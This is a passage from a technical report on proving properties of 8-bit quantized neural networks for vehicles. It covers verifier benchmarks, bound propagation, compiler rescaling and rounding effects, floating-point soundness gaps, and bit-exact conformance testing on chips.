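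| Hidden layers | Radius | δ = 1.7 | δ = 1.9 | δ = 2.1 | δ = 2.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 × 100 | 4 | 97 / 100 / 36 | 86 / 85 / 61 | 46 / 46 / 25 | 18 / 16 / 6 |
| 1 × 100 | 8 | 99 / 97 / 27 | 99 / 99 / 82 | 98 / 100 / 79 | 93 / 100 / 73 |
| 1 × 100 | 12 | 100 / 97 / 27 | 100 / 100 / 93 | 100 / 100 / 98 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| 2 × 100 | 4 | 99 / 92 / 35 | 100 / 98 / 62 | 100 / 99 / 73 | 100 / 100 / 92 |
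| 2 × 100 | 8 | 98 / 86 / 23 | 100 / 100 / 52 | 100 / 100 / 81 | 100 / 100 / 91 |
| 2 × 100 | 12 | 90 / 87 / 23 | 99 / 99 / 52 | 99 / 99 / 88 | 100 / 100 / 97 |

Of the 2,400 cases, the 20 threads decided 179, ReLU splitting 200 and EQEV 924. ReLU splitting decided only 21 more cases than the threads, with nearly 17 times as many processors. EQEV used the same number of processors as ReLU splitting, so its advantage over ReLU splitting comes from how it divides and manages the work. Its advantage over the 20 threads is also partly due to the extra hardware.

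At a radius of 12 and a tolerance of 2.3, all three methods timed out on every image for the network with one hidden layer. EQEV did much better at a tolerance of 1.7, probably because many of those cases have counterexamples, which are inputs on which the outputs differ by δ or more. The solver returns "SAT" (satisfiable) when it finds a counterexample and "UNSAT" when none exists, which means the networks are δ-equivalent on the region. A region with a larger radius contains more candidate counterexamples, which would explain why EQEV left fewer cases undecided at radius 12 than at radius 4 when the tolerance was 1.7.

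Cases further from the boundary are much easier. For the network with one hidden layer, EQEV refuted a tolerance of 1 for all 100 images at each radius. At radius 4, it proved a tolerance of 3 for all 100 images in 2,633 seconds, about 26 seconds each. An engineer who can accept a larger δ may get a proof quickly, but the original network then needs a larger winning margin. Under the earlier margin rule, a tolerance of 3 requires a margin of 6.

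Huang, Yang and colleagues also compared EQEV with QEBVerif, which they ran on 20 threads. At radius 4, QEBVerif left 85 images undecided and EQEV left 35 when the tolerance was 1.7. When the tolerance was 2.3, QEBVerif left 62 and EQEV left 92. These figures don't show which tool is better, because the two networks had different weights, quantization schemes and input scaling, and the researchers had picked tolerances that were hard for EQEV's network. In QEBVerif, bound propagation settled nearly all of the decided cases within five seconds, and the MILP stage hardly ever finished in time.

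### Differences across the whole input space

The researchers then raised the radius until it covered every possible image. Besides the two networks in the table, they tested two small convolutional networks, one with four channels and one with two. For three of the four networks, EQEV found an input on which the original and quantized outputs differed by at least 20, roughly ten times the differences near test images. For the network with two hidden layers, it found a difference of at least 1.7 and timed out at every larger tolerance.

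Huang, Yang and colleagues attribute this to calibration. The scales and zero points come from training data, so they keep the two networks' outputs close on similar images but can fail to do so on other images. Many of these other inputs are meaningless noise, but a damaged camera could also produce frames unlike the training data, and an equivalence proof around normal images would not cover them.

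The results also show that solving times are erratic. For the two-channel convolutional network, EQEV took 508 seconds to find a difference of at least 20, but failed to find one of at least 2.3 within 30 minutes, even though any input that produces a difference of 20 also meets the 2.3 threshold. Engineers looking for a counterexample at one tolerance may therefore find one sooner by also trying larger tolerances.

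### The cost of a proof and the size of the networks

A case that reaches the 30-minute limit on 336 processors uses 168 CPU-hours, as much as one processor running for a week. If all the processors stayed reserved throughout, the EQEV runs in the table used about 318,000 CPU-hours in total, or about 344 for each of the 924 decided cases. Each case covers the inputs close to a single image.

With hundreds of images to check, it is more efficient to start by running each image on its own processor. This avoids the work wasted by uneven splits, and 336 processors can handle 336 images at once. Engineers can then use divide-and-conquer solving only for important images that remain undecided.

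The networks in these experiments are tiny compared with those used in vehicles. The one with a single hidden layer has 784 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 79,400 weights, and the one with two has 89,400. The convolutional networks have only about 1,000 and 2,000 weights. Alpamayo 1.5 has 10 billion, more than 110,000 times as many as the largest of these networks.

Adding processors can't close this gap. If each split divides a subproblem in two, 336 processors can simultaneously run all the subproblems from eight rounds of splitting, and a million processors can do so for only 19 rounds. A network with thousands of uncertain neurons may need far more. A verifier for such a network has to settle most subproblems without splitting them, which requires good bounds.

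### Interval bounds on a GPU

A graphics processing unit (GPU) carries out the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once. This suits bound propagation, which consists mostly of multiplications and additions, but works poorly for constraint solvers, which make long sequences of decisions that depend on one another.

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, built a complete verifier for quantized networks that runs entirely on a GPU. It describes the range of each input to a neuron by a midpoint m_i and a half-width h_i. The midpoint and half-width of the accumulator are then

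m = Σ w_i m_i + b

h = Σ |w_i| h_i

For the example neuron, with inputs of 31 and 18 that can each change by one step, m is 246 and h is 12 + 7 = 19, so the accumulator lies between 227 and 265. Rounding and clipping never reverse the order of two numbers, so the verifier can apply them to both ends of this range to get the range of the output. A whole layer needs two matrix multiplications, one with the weights and one with their absolute values.

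If the lowest possible output for the correct class is above the highest possible output for every other class, the network is robust on the whole region. Otherwise, the verifier goes through these steps:

1. It searches the region for a counterexample, following the slopes of the quantized network as EQV does.
2. If it finds one, it reports that the network is vulnerable.
3. If it finds none, it cuts the region in two along the input with the widest range and puts both halves on a list.
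4. It takes the next region from the list, computes its bounds and repeats the process until the list is empty.

The cutting always ends because quantized inputs are whole numbers, so each region eventually shrinks to a single input, for which the bounds are exact. With real-valued inputs, a region can be cut forever, and interval bounds may never settle the question.

In practice, the verifier can take a very long time to finish. For example, a network might take a single integer x from 0 to 4 and output x + 1 for the correct class and x for a rival. The correct class always has the higher output, but its interval bounds of 1 to 5 overlap the rival's bounds of 0 to 4. The bounds still touch when only two values of x are left, so the verifier has to check all five values separately. An MNIST image with a radius of 1 has up to 3^784 possible inputs, or about 10^374.

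Lechner and colleagues avoided most of this work by training the networks to be easy to verify. During training, they computed interval bounds for each image and adjusted the weights to separate the correct class's range from the others. They tested the method on two 8-bit convolutional networks with a limit of 20 seconds per image. An image counts as certified if the network classifies it correctly and the verifier proves it robust.

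| Test data | Accuracy | Certified, r = 1 | Certified, r = 4 | Undecided without cutting, r = 4 | Undecided with cutting, r = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% | 3.51% | 3.47% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% | 19.23% | 18.51% |

The improved bit-vector method from Henzinger and colleagues had certified 53% of MNIST images and 36% of Fashion-MNIST images at radius 4, using smaller networks and much more time per image. But the networks differed as well as the verifiers, and the last two columns show that training accounted for most of the difference in results. Cutting regions in two settled only 0.04% of the MNIST images and 0.72% of the Fashion-MNIST images. A manufacturer that can still retrain its network may therefore gain more from this kind of training than from a larger cluster.

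The training method failed on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. One network reached 83.1% accuracy, but the verifier certified none of its images even at radius 1. The verifier certified some images for two other networks, but they classified only 30.0% and 39.6% of the photographs correctly. Lechner and colleagues traced the problem to clipping. The computed ranges grew until they hit the limits of the 8-bit format, where the slope is zero and training gets no signal about which way to adjust the weights. Larger networks had the same problem. A car's camera network has to handle far more varied images than CIFAR-10 contains, so this method isn't ready for use in cars.

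Their number format is also simpler than PyTorch's. It has no zero points, usually restricts scales to powers of two, and rounds down. Adapting the bounds should be fairly easy, because rounding to the nearest integer also preserves order, but the verifier would need this change to handle networks from a standard toolchain.

### Branch and bound for real-valued networks

The fastest verifiers for networks over the real numbers combine GPU bound propagation with splitting, a method known as branch and bound. They enclose each uncertain ReLU between straight lines and compute a lower limit on the correct class's lead. If the limit is positive, the subproblem is finished. If not, the verifier splits on a ReLU or on the input range and bounds both halves. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), this works well on GPUs because the bounds of different subproblems are independent, so the GPU can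 compute many of them together.

The subproblems can also help one another. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, turn each finished subproblem into a constraint on the rest. Suppose the verifier has proved the specification for all inputs that leave neurons 1 and 3 both inactive. With z = 1 for an active neuron and z = 0 for an inactive one, any remaining counterexample must satisfy

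z_1 + z_3 ≥ 1

Adding this inequality can tighten the bounds in other branches, including branches that have not yet split on either neuron. The method then tries to drop neurons that the proof didn't need, which strengthens the constraint. EQEV's subproblems, by contrast, are independent.

Branch and bound doesn't transfer directly to quantized networks. According to *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026), verifiers typically split a neuron into one case for each straight segment of its activation function. An 8-bit neuron would then need up to 256 cases. Splitting the neuron's range in half creates only two cases, but the verifier may have to repeat the split several times for each neuron.

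Later papers have extended branch and bound. *FocusBranch* (2026) spreads the work over several GPUs to check robustness when only a few pixels change. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) applies the method to relational properties, which include the equivalence of two networks.

### What the competition's tools accept

In the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, ten of the 13 tools ran on a machine with a GPU. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which includes the method from Zhou and colleagues, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. Each tool ran on a single rented machine, and the time limits averaged less than two and a half minutes per case.

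The largest network in the competition has 138 million weights, but the overall score is a poor measure of performance on networks of that size. Only 18 cases involve that network, while 1,080 involve sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights.

The competition results also give a rough idea of how much splitting helps. One entry, SuperSimple, searches for counterexamples and computes bounds with the same software library as α,β-CROWN, but never splits a problem. It produced 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Some of the difference is due to SuperSimple running without a GPU. Even so, splitting appears to matter far more in the competition than it did for the quantized networks of Lechner and colleagues, whose training had already made most images easy to verify.

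None of this applies directly to an 8-bit network. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe no benchmark with 8-bit integer arithmetic. Neither do Ladner and colleagues for 2026, although a few of that year's benchmarks still lack descriptions. The tool developers' summaries don't mention 8-bit integer operations in either year.

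The closest benchmark in both years consists of three networks that recognize traffic signs. They have between 0.9 and 1.8 million weights, nearly all restricted to −1 or +1. The verifiers α,β-CROWN and PyRAT entered every benchmark in both years, so they accept at least this extreme form of quantization. However, these networks use a sign function where an 8-bit network rescales, rounds and clips, so supporting them doesn't show that a tool can model a vehicle's integer arithmetic.

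PyRAT may come closer, because it also supports the floor function, which rounds down. Engineers could write rounding to the nearest integer as floor(x + 0.5) and build clipping from two ReLUs, as EQV does. They would have to test whether PyRAT's bounds remain useful after many layers of rounding. The competition's new specification format, VNN-LIB 2.0, would also help. It lets one specification refer to several networks, so engineers can state δ-equivalence in a form that different tools can read.

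A dedicated GPU verifier for 8-bit networks may no longer take years to write. Two developers built Vibecheck, which finished second in 2026 with 3,108 decided cases, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The organizers recorded no wrong answers from it, but they generally reject a claimed proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. A manufacturer would therefore need stronger evidence of soundness before relying on such a tool.

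Until a suitable verifier exists, engineers can use the margin rule and split the task between two kinds of tool. A GPU verifier can prove the original network's margin, and an equivalence checker such as EQEV can prove the bound on the quantization error. The GPU verifier can handle much larger networks, so the equivalence proof limits how large a network engineers can verify this way.

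## How the compiled network on the chip differs from the verified model

Every proof described so far is about a mathematical model of a network. The vehicle runs the compiled network, the executable that a chip maker's tools produce from the quantized network for a particular chip. A proof carries over to the vehicle if the model and the compiled network are bit-exact, meaning they agree in every bit of every output. It can also carry over if engineers have bounded the difference and the proof leaves enough margin for it. *Is INT8 Portable?* found that outputs can differ from chip to chip. These differences arise in the steps between the training software and the chip.

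### The exchange file

Engineers usually train a network in a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, save it in an exchange file and pass the file to the chip maker's compiler. TensorFlow Lite, which Google now calls LiteRT, is TensorFlow's own file format and software for small devices. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is a common format that works with many frameworks and chips. It describes a network as a graph of standard operations, called operators.

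The file may describe the quantized network only indirectly. A common pattern converts a layer's integers back to real numbers, performs a floating-point operation and quantizes the result. The compiler then replaces this pattern with integer arithmetic. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) compares the two versions for language models. Their results would be identical in exact arithmetic, but they apply the scales at different stages, so floating-point rounding makes the results differ slightly. A verifier that takes its model from the file therefore has to work out which integer operations the compiler will use.

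ONNX doesn't specify every detail of the arithmetic. Its quantization operator rounds halves to the nearest even integer, but according to emmtrix's *Numerical Precision in ONNX and AI Inference*, the format can leave the precision of accumulators unspecified. ONNX also doesn't fix the order in which a chip adds up products. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) describes the operator definitions as "sometimes lacking critical details". The definitions also change, so a verifier needs to know which version a file uses. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) counted 217 updates to ONNX operators over 18 versions.

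The SONNX working group is preparing a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems and presented its first results at the DATE conference in 2026, according to DATE's *SONNX*. Another operator standard, the *TOSA Specification*, is meant to define the precision, clipping and scaling of every operator, which is closer to what a verifier needs.

### Layers that the compiler merges, moves or replaces

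Compilers merge neighbouring layers so that the chip can process them in one pass, which removes a rounding step. Suppose the layer after the example neuron multiplies that neuron's output by 1.5 and keeps the same scale. If the two layers run separately, 2.46 rounds to 2, and multiplying by 1.5 gives 3. If the compiler merges them, the chip computes 2.46 × 1.5 = 3.69, which rounds to 4. EQV reproduces PyTorch's merging of layers, but a chip maker's compiler may merge other combinations. The verifier therefore needs the network graph after merging.

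Some operators have no integer version on a given chip, and the toolchain may leave them in floating point without stopping. Yadav (2026), in *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?*, prevented this by setting TensorFlow's converter to stop at such operators. Even an all-integer network can be split across two processors. *FAME* (2026) describes a research platform that runs some layers on an accelerator and the others, including the first and last, on the main processor. Each processor has its own code for rescaling and rounding.

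Chips often use lookup tables for smooth functions. *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (2025) uses one for the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that keeps a controller's output between −1 and 1. A table with an 8-bit input needs only 256 entries, so a verifier can copy it exactly. A verifier that uses the mathematical function instead will be slightly wrong wherever the table holds a rounded value.

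For each layer, the compiler also chooses a kernel, the routine that carries out the layer's operation on the chip. NVIDIA's compiler, TensorRT, times several kernels on the target chip and keeps the fastest, so two builds of the same network can contain different kernels. Using a different kernel can change the result of a floating-point sum, but not an integer sum.

TensorRT's 4-bit floating-point format causes a further problem, because the verifiers described earlier treat every scale as a constant. NVIDIA's *Quantization Schemes* requires dynamic quantization for activations in this format, so the chip computes their scales from the data while the network runs. A verifier would have to model how the chip calculates these scales for each input.

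### Scales as an integer multiplier and a shift

The example neuron multiplies its accumulator by 0.01, which integer hardware can't do directly. The compiler replaces the combined scale with an integer multiplier m and a right shift by n bits:

scale ≈ m / 2^n

In its compiler manual, the chip maker Sophgo converts a scale of 0.1234 into the multiplier 2,119,995,857 and a shift of 34 bits. The same method converts 0.01 into the multiplier 1,374,389,535 and a shift of 37 bits, which together represent a value that is too large by about two parts in ten billion.

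Smaller multipliers are less precise but need less circuitry. In *Rescaling-Aware Training for Efficient Deployment of Deep Learning Models on Full-Integer Hardware*, Müller, García-Ortiz and colleagues (2025) found that reducing multipliers from 32 bits to 4 shrinks a chip's arithmetic units by 35–58%. With 8-bit multipliers, two of the three image classifiers they tested kept their accuracy and the third fell from 71.28% to 70.93%. With 4-bit multipliers, accuracy fell by 5.9 to 16.5 percentage points. Retraining restored the accuracy of the one classifier they tried it on, but they warn that a retrained network reaches its best accuracy only on hardware with the multiplier width it was retrained for.

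They split the error from rescaling into two parts:

error = s_y · a · (m/2^n − scale) + s_y · d

Here s_y is the output scale, a is the accumulator's value and d is the rounding error, which is at most half a step. The first part grows with the accumulator. For the example neuron, the nearest 8-bit multiplier is 164 with a shift of 14, which gives a scale of about 0.01001. An accumulator of 20,040 should rescale to 200.4 and round to 200. With the 8-bit multiplier, it rescales to 200.6 and rounds to 201. EQV's constraints would give 200 if they used the original scale. Engineers can avoid this error by giving the verifier m/2^n, but they need the compiler's values of m and n. They may need a separate pair for each neuron or channel, because many networks use a different weight scale for each one.

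### Rounding rules

If the example neuron receives inputs of 29 and 14, its products are 12 × 29 = 348 and −7 × 14 = −98. The accumulator is 250, and multiplying by 0.01 gives exactly 2.5, so the output depends on how the chip rounds halves. The table compares this case with 2.58, which isn't a tie.

| Rule | Where it applies | 2.5 becomes | 2.58 becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest integer, halves up | EQV's constraints; LiteRT's arithmetic as Müller and colleagues describe it | 3 | 3 |
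| Nearest integer, halves to even | The zonotope method of Debbas and colleagues; PyTorch's function torch.round | 2 | 3 |
| Drop the fraction | The formula of Henzinger and colleagues | 2 | 2 |

Huang and colleagues say that EQV precisely captures PyTorch's quantization scheme, but its constraints round values halfway between two integers differently from torch.round. PyTorch runs quantized layers through separate libraries for different processors, so engineers should check the rounding rule in the library they use. Henzinger and colleagues describe their rule as rounding to the nearest value, but their formula rounds down. A verifier built from the description would round about half of all accumulator values differently from one built from the formula.

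Dropping the fraction instead of rounding to the nearest integer can also noticeably reduce accuracy. Li, Kumar M and colleagues (2026), in *ZTA-Q*, built an accelerator for TensorFlow Lite networks on a reconfigurable chip. Using MobileNetV2, a common small classifier, it classified 67.0% of 1,000 test images correctly without rounding and 71.0% with rounding. TensorFlow Lite itself classified 72.0% correctly. The rounding circuits needed about 11% more of the chip's logic cells but didn't slow the network down.

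This accelerator rounds twice, once after multiplying and once after shifting. For the example neuron, its 16-bit multiplier would be 20,972. Multiplying by 250 and dividing by 2^15 gives 160.004, which rounds to 160. Dividing by 2^6 then gives exactly 2.5, so the second rounding still has to break a tie. That rounding uses the number's sign and the discarded bits but not the last bit kept, so it can't be rounding halves to even.

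On complete test sets, the accelerator's accuracy was within 0.25 percentage points of TensorFlow Lite's for every network, but similar accuracy doesn't mean that the outputs were identical bit for bit. MobileNetV1 scored 68.95% on both, but some of its outputs must have differed, because its top-five accuracy differed by 0.01 points. Top-five accuracy counts an image as correct if the right class is among the five highest outputs.

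### How often exact ties occur

How often ties occur depends on the scale. With a shift of k bits and no multiplier, one accumulator value in 2^k is a tie, or one in 128 for a shift of 7. With a scale of exactly 0.01, ties occur at 50, 150, 250 and so on, or one value in 100. If accumulator values are evenly spread, a layer of 10,000 neurons with this scale has about 100 ties per camera frame.

With a 32-bit multiplier, ties can disappear. For example, the compiler can store a scale of 0.01 as the multiplier 1,374,389,535 with a shift of 37. Because this multiplier is odd, a tie would require an accumulator value of at least 2^36, which doesn't fit in 32 bits. An accumulator value of 250 rescales to about 2.5000000005 and becomes 3, whether the chip rounds halves up or to even. If the compiler had rounded the multiplier down to 1,374,389,534, the result would be about 2.4999999987, which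 becomes 2. A verifier that rounds halves correctly but uses the original scale of 0.01 can therefore still predict the wrong output.

These tiny differences are hard to represent in an integer-programming solver. The rescaled value exceeds 2.5 by about half a billionth, which is less than the one-billionth tolerance that Mistry and colleagues set for their solver. The hardware in *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* avoids the multiplication by storing the accumulator values at which the output changes, and a verifier could do the same. With the multiplier ending in 535, the example neuron outputs 3 when the accumulator is between 250 and 349, and constraints based on these whole numbers contain no tiny fractions.

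If engineers don't know how the chip rounds halves, they can set the verifier to allow both results. In EQV's rounding constraints, setting ε to 0 allows 2.5 to become either 2 or 3. The proof then covers both rounding rules, but the solver may find counterexamples that never occur on the chip.

Adding the zero point at a different stage can also change how a tie rounds. Horizon Robotics' formula for its Journey 6 chip adds it after rounding. If halves go to even and the zero point is 1, 2.5 becomes 2 + 1 = 3. If the chip instead adds the zero point first, it rounds 3.5 to 4. Debbas and colleagues use symmetric quantization, with a zero point of 0, so this difference doesn't affect their method.

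### Overflow and the order of addition

Adding integers in any order gives the same total, as long as the accumulator doesn't overflow. In Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, weights lie between −127 and 127, and an activation can differ from its zero point by at most 255. Each product is therefore at most 32,385 in magnitude. A 32-bit accumulator can hold the sum of about 66,000 such products, and few neurons have that many inputs.

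A narrower accumulator is more likely to overflow, and the result then depends on whether the chip clips or wraps around. Suppose a 16-bit accumulator clips at 32,767 and adds 30,000, 10,000 and −10,000. In that order, it clips after the second number and ends at 22,767. If it adds −10,000 before 10,000, it ends at the correct total of 30,000. An accumulator that wraps around gives the same result in every order, and that result is correct if the final total fits. The integer-programming encodings described earlier assume no overflow. Bound propagation can check this assumption because it computes a range for every accumulator.

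Floating-point sums can depend on the order of addition even without overflow, because the processor rounds after each addition. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53. In 64-bit floating point, working from left to right gives 0, because 2^53 + 1 rounds back to 2^53. Subtracting 2^53 before adding 1 gives the correct answer, 1.

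The same thing can happen with the example neuron. Suppose a processor converts the neuron's integers back to real numbers and adds the two products in 32-bit floating point, using the common fused multiply-add instruction, which rounds only once. If it starts with the first product, the rescaled result is about 2.4999998, which rounds to 2. If it starts with the second, the result is exactly 2.5, which becomes 3 if halves round up. With integer arithmetic, the accumulator holds 250 in either order.

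Processors change the order of addition to save time. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) explains that GPU kernels reorder sums and merge operators, and that the timing of parallel calculations also affects the order. Repeated runs on one GPU can therefore give slightly different outputs, and always using the same kernels doesn't fully prevent this. Yadav cites a study by Schlögl and colleagues in which the same network and input produced numerically different outputs across 75 processor platforms.

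Quantization can make a deployed network easier to verify because, once engineers have fixed the multipliers, shifts and rounding rules, an integer network has exactly one correct output for each input, while a floating-point network can have several. But this only helps if chip makers follow those rules. In TensorFlow's *quantization spec*, which describes the 8-bit scheme for hardware developers, Google says it is "impossible to provide any hard guarantees".

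### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its "safe" verdicts hold for the network in exact arithmetic. They call it practically sound if the verdicts also hold for every output the deployed network can produce, given the hardware's precision, rounding and order of operations.

A verifier can compute theoretically sound ranges in floating point by rounding each lower limit down and each upper limit up. Szász and colleagues proved that such a range also contains the hardware's result if the verifier adds in the same fixed order as the hardware, with the same precision and rounding. If the order is unknown or can vary, the hardware's result may lie outside the range. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't solve the problem. The researchers suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard.

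Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on networks whose answers depended on the precision or order of the arithmetic. None was practically sound, because all of them wrongly certified images in the test that varied the precision and in the hardest of the three tests that varied the order. Four passed the second-hardest order test, which the researchers attribute to luck. The verifiers included β-CROWN, part of the competition winner α,β-CROWN. The researchers designed the networks to expose this weakness, so the results show that false proofs are possible but not how common they are for ordinary networks.

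Adding a worst-case allowance for rounding errors can cover every order, but it can also use up much of a network's margin. In Yao and colleagues' tests of language models and similar networks, the worst-case limits for single operators were 100 to 1,000 times larger than the measured differences between GPUs.

Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible route to practical soundness because its rounding error is bounded, but they don't test any quantized networks. A verifier such as EQV could be practically sound for an integer network if its constraints match the chip's merged layers, multipliers and rounding rules. The margin rule described earlier also avoids part of the problem. It uses the original network only as a step in the proof, so the order in which a processor would run that network's operations doesn't matter. However, the order of operations can still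 affect rounding in any layers that the compiler leaves in floating point.

### TensorFlow Lite and its reference kernels

Chip makers and software developers often provide both a simple reference version of a kernel, which defines the correct result, and a faster version for everyday use. Yadav found that TensorFlow Lite, run with its default settings on an ordinary computer, doesn't reproduce the results of its own reference kernels. With these settings, it passes most of the network to a faster library.

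An 8-bit classifier got 262 of 300 photographs right with the default settings and 265 with the reference kernels. Six predictions changed, and on 65 photographs at least one of the classifier's six outputs differed by more than one integer step. Yadav also compared both methods on 430 quantized classifiers. The average difference in accuracy was only 0.009 percentage points, but for individual networks, the reference kernels got from 13 fewer to 8 more photographs right out of about 300. Engineers who use the default settings to check a verified model may therefore be comparing it with arithmetic the chip doesn't use.

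Yadav also ran the classifiers on two microcontrollers, small chips much simpler than a car's driving computer. On the ESP32-S3, the outputs matched those of the reference kernels exactly, including the main classifier's outputs on 20 photographs. But that classifier ran only after Yadav repaired one of the manufacturer's fast kernels, which was writing outside its assigned memory and crashing the board.

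The other chip, the RP2040, matched the reference in every layer before one that averages values across the image. For the three networks that fit on the chip, the final outputs matched exactly on 5, 18 and 17 of 20 photographs. The chip chose a different class in 3 of the 60 cases. Yadav traced the mismatch to the averaging kernel but didn't find the cause.

Further tests of the ESP32-S3's fast kernels exposed three more defects. One was in a kernel that finds the largest value in each part of an image and can also apply a merged activation function. The kernel ignored the function's lower limit when the number of channels was four more than a multiple of eight. None of Yadav's deployed networks triggered this defect, and the manufacturer has since accepted a fix. For a network that did trigger it, even an exact model of the merged layer would have predicted the chip's output incorrectly.

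## Checking the deployed code and the hardware it runs on

The easiest way to check that a proof applies to the vehicle is to run the chip and the verified model on the same sample inputs and compare their outputs. To cover every input, engineers can verify the program's source code or generate the code together with a proved limit on its error. These checks assume that the chip's memory works, so memory faults need a separate proof.

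### Comparing outputs bit by bit

Conformance testing runs the same inputs through the chip and a reference model and compares the results. The reference should be the integer model that the verifier analysed, including the compiler's merged layers, multipliers and rounding rules. The results should match exactly, because an error of one step in an inner layer can grow in later layers. Yadav's microcontroller tests exposed several faulty kernels, and Yadav used speed and energy measurements from the main board only after the board's outputs matched the reference exactly.

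A match means little if the outputs are saturated, that is, at one of the limits of the 8-bit format. Yadav's networks end with softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities. Suppose the correct scores are 9 for one class and 0 for the other five. Softmax gives about 0.9994 for the winner and 0.0001 for each of the others, and these become the integers 127 and −128. If a faulty kernel raised the winning score to 12, the output integers would be the same.

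On 20 test photographs, 111 of the main classifier's 120 output values were saturated, meaning they were at a limit, so a small error could show up in only nine. Saturation also made the RP2040, the less accurate of the two boards, look more accurate than it was. On one image, three networks produced 18 outputs on that board. All seven saturated outputs matched, but only three of the other eleven did. One of the networks matched on all six of its outputs, five of which were saturated.

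Yadav therefore also compared the 120 values just before softmax. None was at a limit, and the other board, the ESP32-S3, matched them all. For one image, Yadav also compared checksums of 52 inner layers, each a short number computed from all the values in a layer. The board matched all 52, while another set of TensorFlow Lite kernels matched only 2. Checking layer by layer also shows where a mismatch begins, and Yadav traced the RP2040's errors to its averaging layer this way.

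Reading out an inner layer can stop the compiler from merging it with its neighbours, so the test program may differ from the one in the vehicle. Engineers should also compare the final outputs of the unmodified program.

Ordinary camera frames aren't enough as test inputs. Even if 20 independently chosen frames all match, the true mismatch rate could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. It makes sense to add inputs that produce rounding ties, reach the clipping limits or come close to violating the specification. A verifier can find inputs of the last kind.

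Kernels also need testing on the exact layer sizes that the vehicle uses. When Yadav tested other sizes on the ESP32-S3, a recent release of the chip's fast kernels passed only 318 of 328 tests until Yadav fixed the three defects mentioned earlier. The deployed networks matched the reference, even though the softmax kernel in the older release they ran on gave different results from the manufacturer's plain version in 49 of 500 random cases. A successful test of one network is therefore weak evidence that another will run correctly on the same chip.

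Engineers have to repeat the comparison after every software update. When the manufacturer fixed the kernel that had crashed the ESP32-S3, its description of the change didn't mention the defect. An update could just as easily introduce a defect without notice.

Integer programs can give identical results on processors with different instruction sets. In *SNN-MLIR*, García Gener and Rollón de Pinedo (2026) compiled two spiking networks, whose neurons exchange on-or-off signals over time, into plain C code. They ran the same 8-bit programs on an Intel desktop processor and a small RISC-V processor. Compared with the floating-point originals, one network had 83 mismatches in 20,000 outputs and the other had 20 in 250. The mismatches were the same on both processors.

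Two processors can agree and both be wrong, since an error in the code generator would affect both. Totals can also hide mismatches. The network with 83 wrong outputs produced 328 signals in total, only one fewer than the original. A vehicle's accelerator needs its own comparison because it runs its maker's kernels instead of this portable code.

### Verifying the program itself

A software verifier can cover the inputs that testing misses. It analyses the program's source code, including the number formats and the order of operations. The engineer writes the input condition as an "assume" statement and the output condition as an "assert" statement. The verifier then searches for an execution that satisfies the input condition but violates the output condition.

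Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, did this with ESBMC, a tool that translates a program into a formula for an SMT solver. One of their examples is a network with two ReLU neurons:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(2·x1 − 3·x2) + ReLU(x1 + 4·x2)

The specification requires an output of at least 2.7 for the inputs 0.749 and 0.498. In real arithmetic, the output is 2.745. With six fractional bits and rounding down, the inputs become 0.734375 and 0.484375 and the output is 2.6875, which violates the specification. (The paper gives 2.6867, which this format can't represent.) Rounding the inputs to the nearest value instead would give 2.75, which meets the specification. Whether the network meets the specification therefore depends on a rounding rule that is in the code but not in the network's formula.

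To make the formulas easier to solve, Sena and colleagues computed a range for each variable and replaced smooth activation functions with lookup tables. They report verifying networks with hundreds of neurons in less than an hour.

A broader test of such tools gave much worse results. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) introduced NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs with known correct verdicts. The programs range from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each of eight verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, they gave the correct verdict for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3% and none for the rest.

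The table shows the three tools with the most correct verdicts, together with PeSCo, the only tool that declared unsafe programs safe.

| Verifier | Correct | Safe program declared unsafe | Unsafe program declared safe | No verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |

PeSCo's ten false proofs are the most serious errors for a vehicle, and all of them concerned complete networks.

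Size was the main obstacle. The average tool gave correct verdicts for 42% of the programs that contained a single small layer (sizes between 2 and 10), but for less than 10% in every category of complete networks. ESBMC ran out of time on 539 programs and out of memory on 211.

Many of the wrong verdicts came from calls to the mathematical library. Activation functions often use routines such as the exponential, whose exact results can differ between C libraries, and many verifiers don't model these routines properly. When Manino and colleagues supplied the source code of one such library, nearly all of CBMC's and Pinaka's errors on the affected programs disappeared. CPAChecker and PeSCo produced more verdicts than before, but most of them were wrong.

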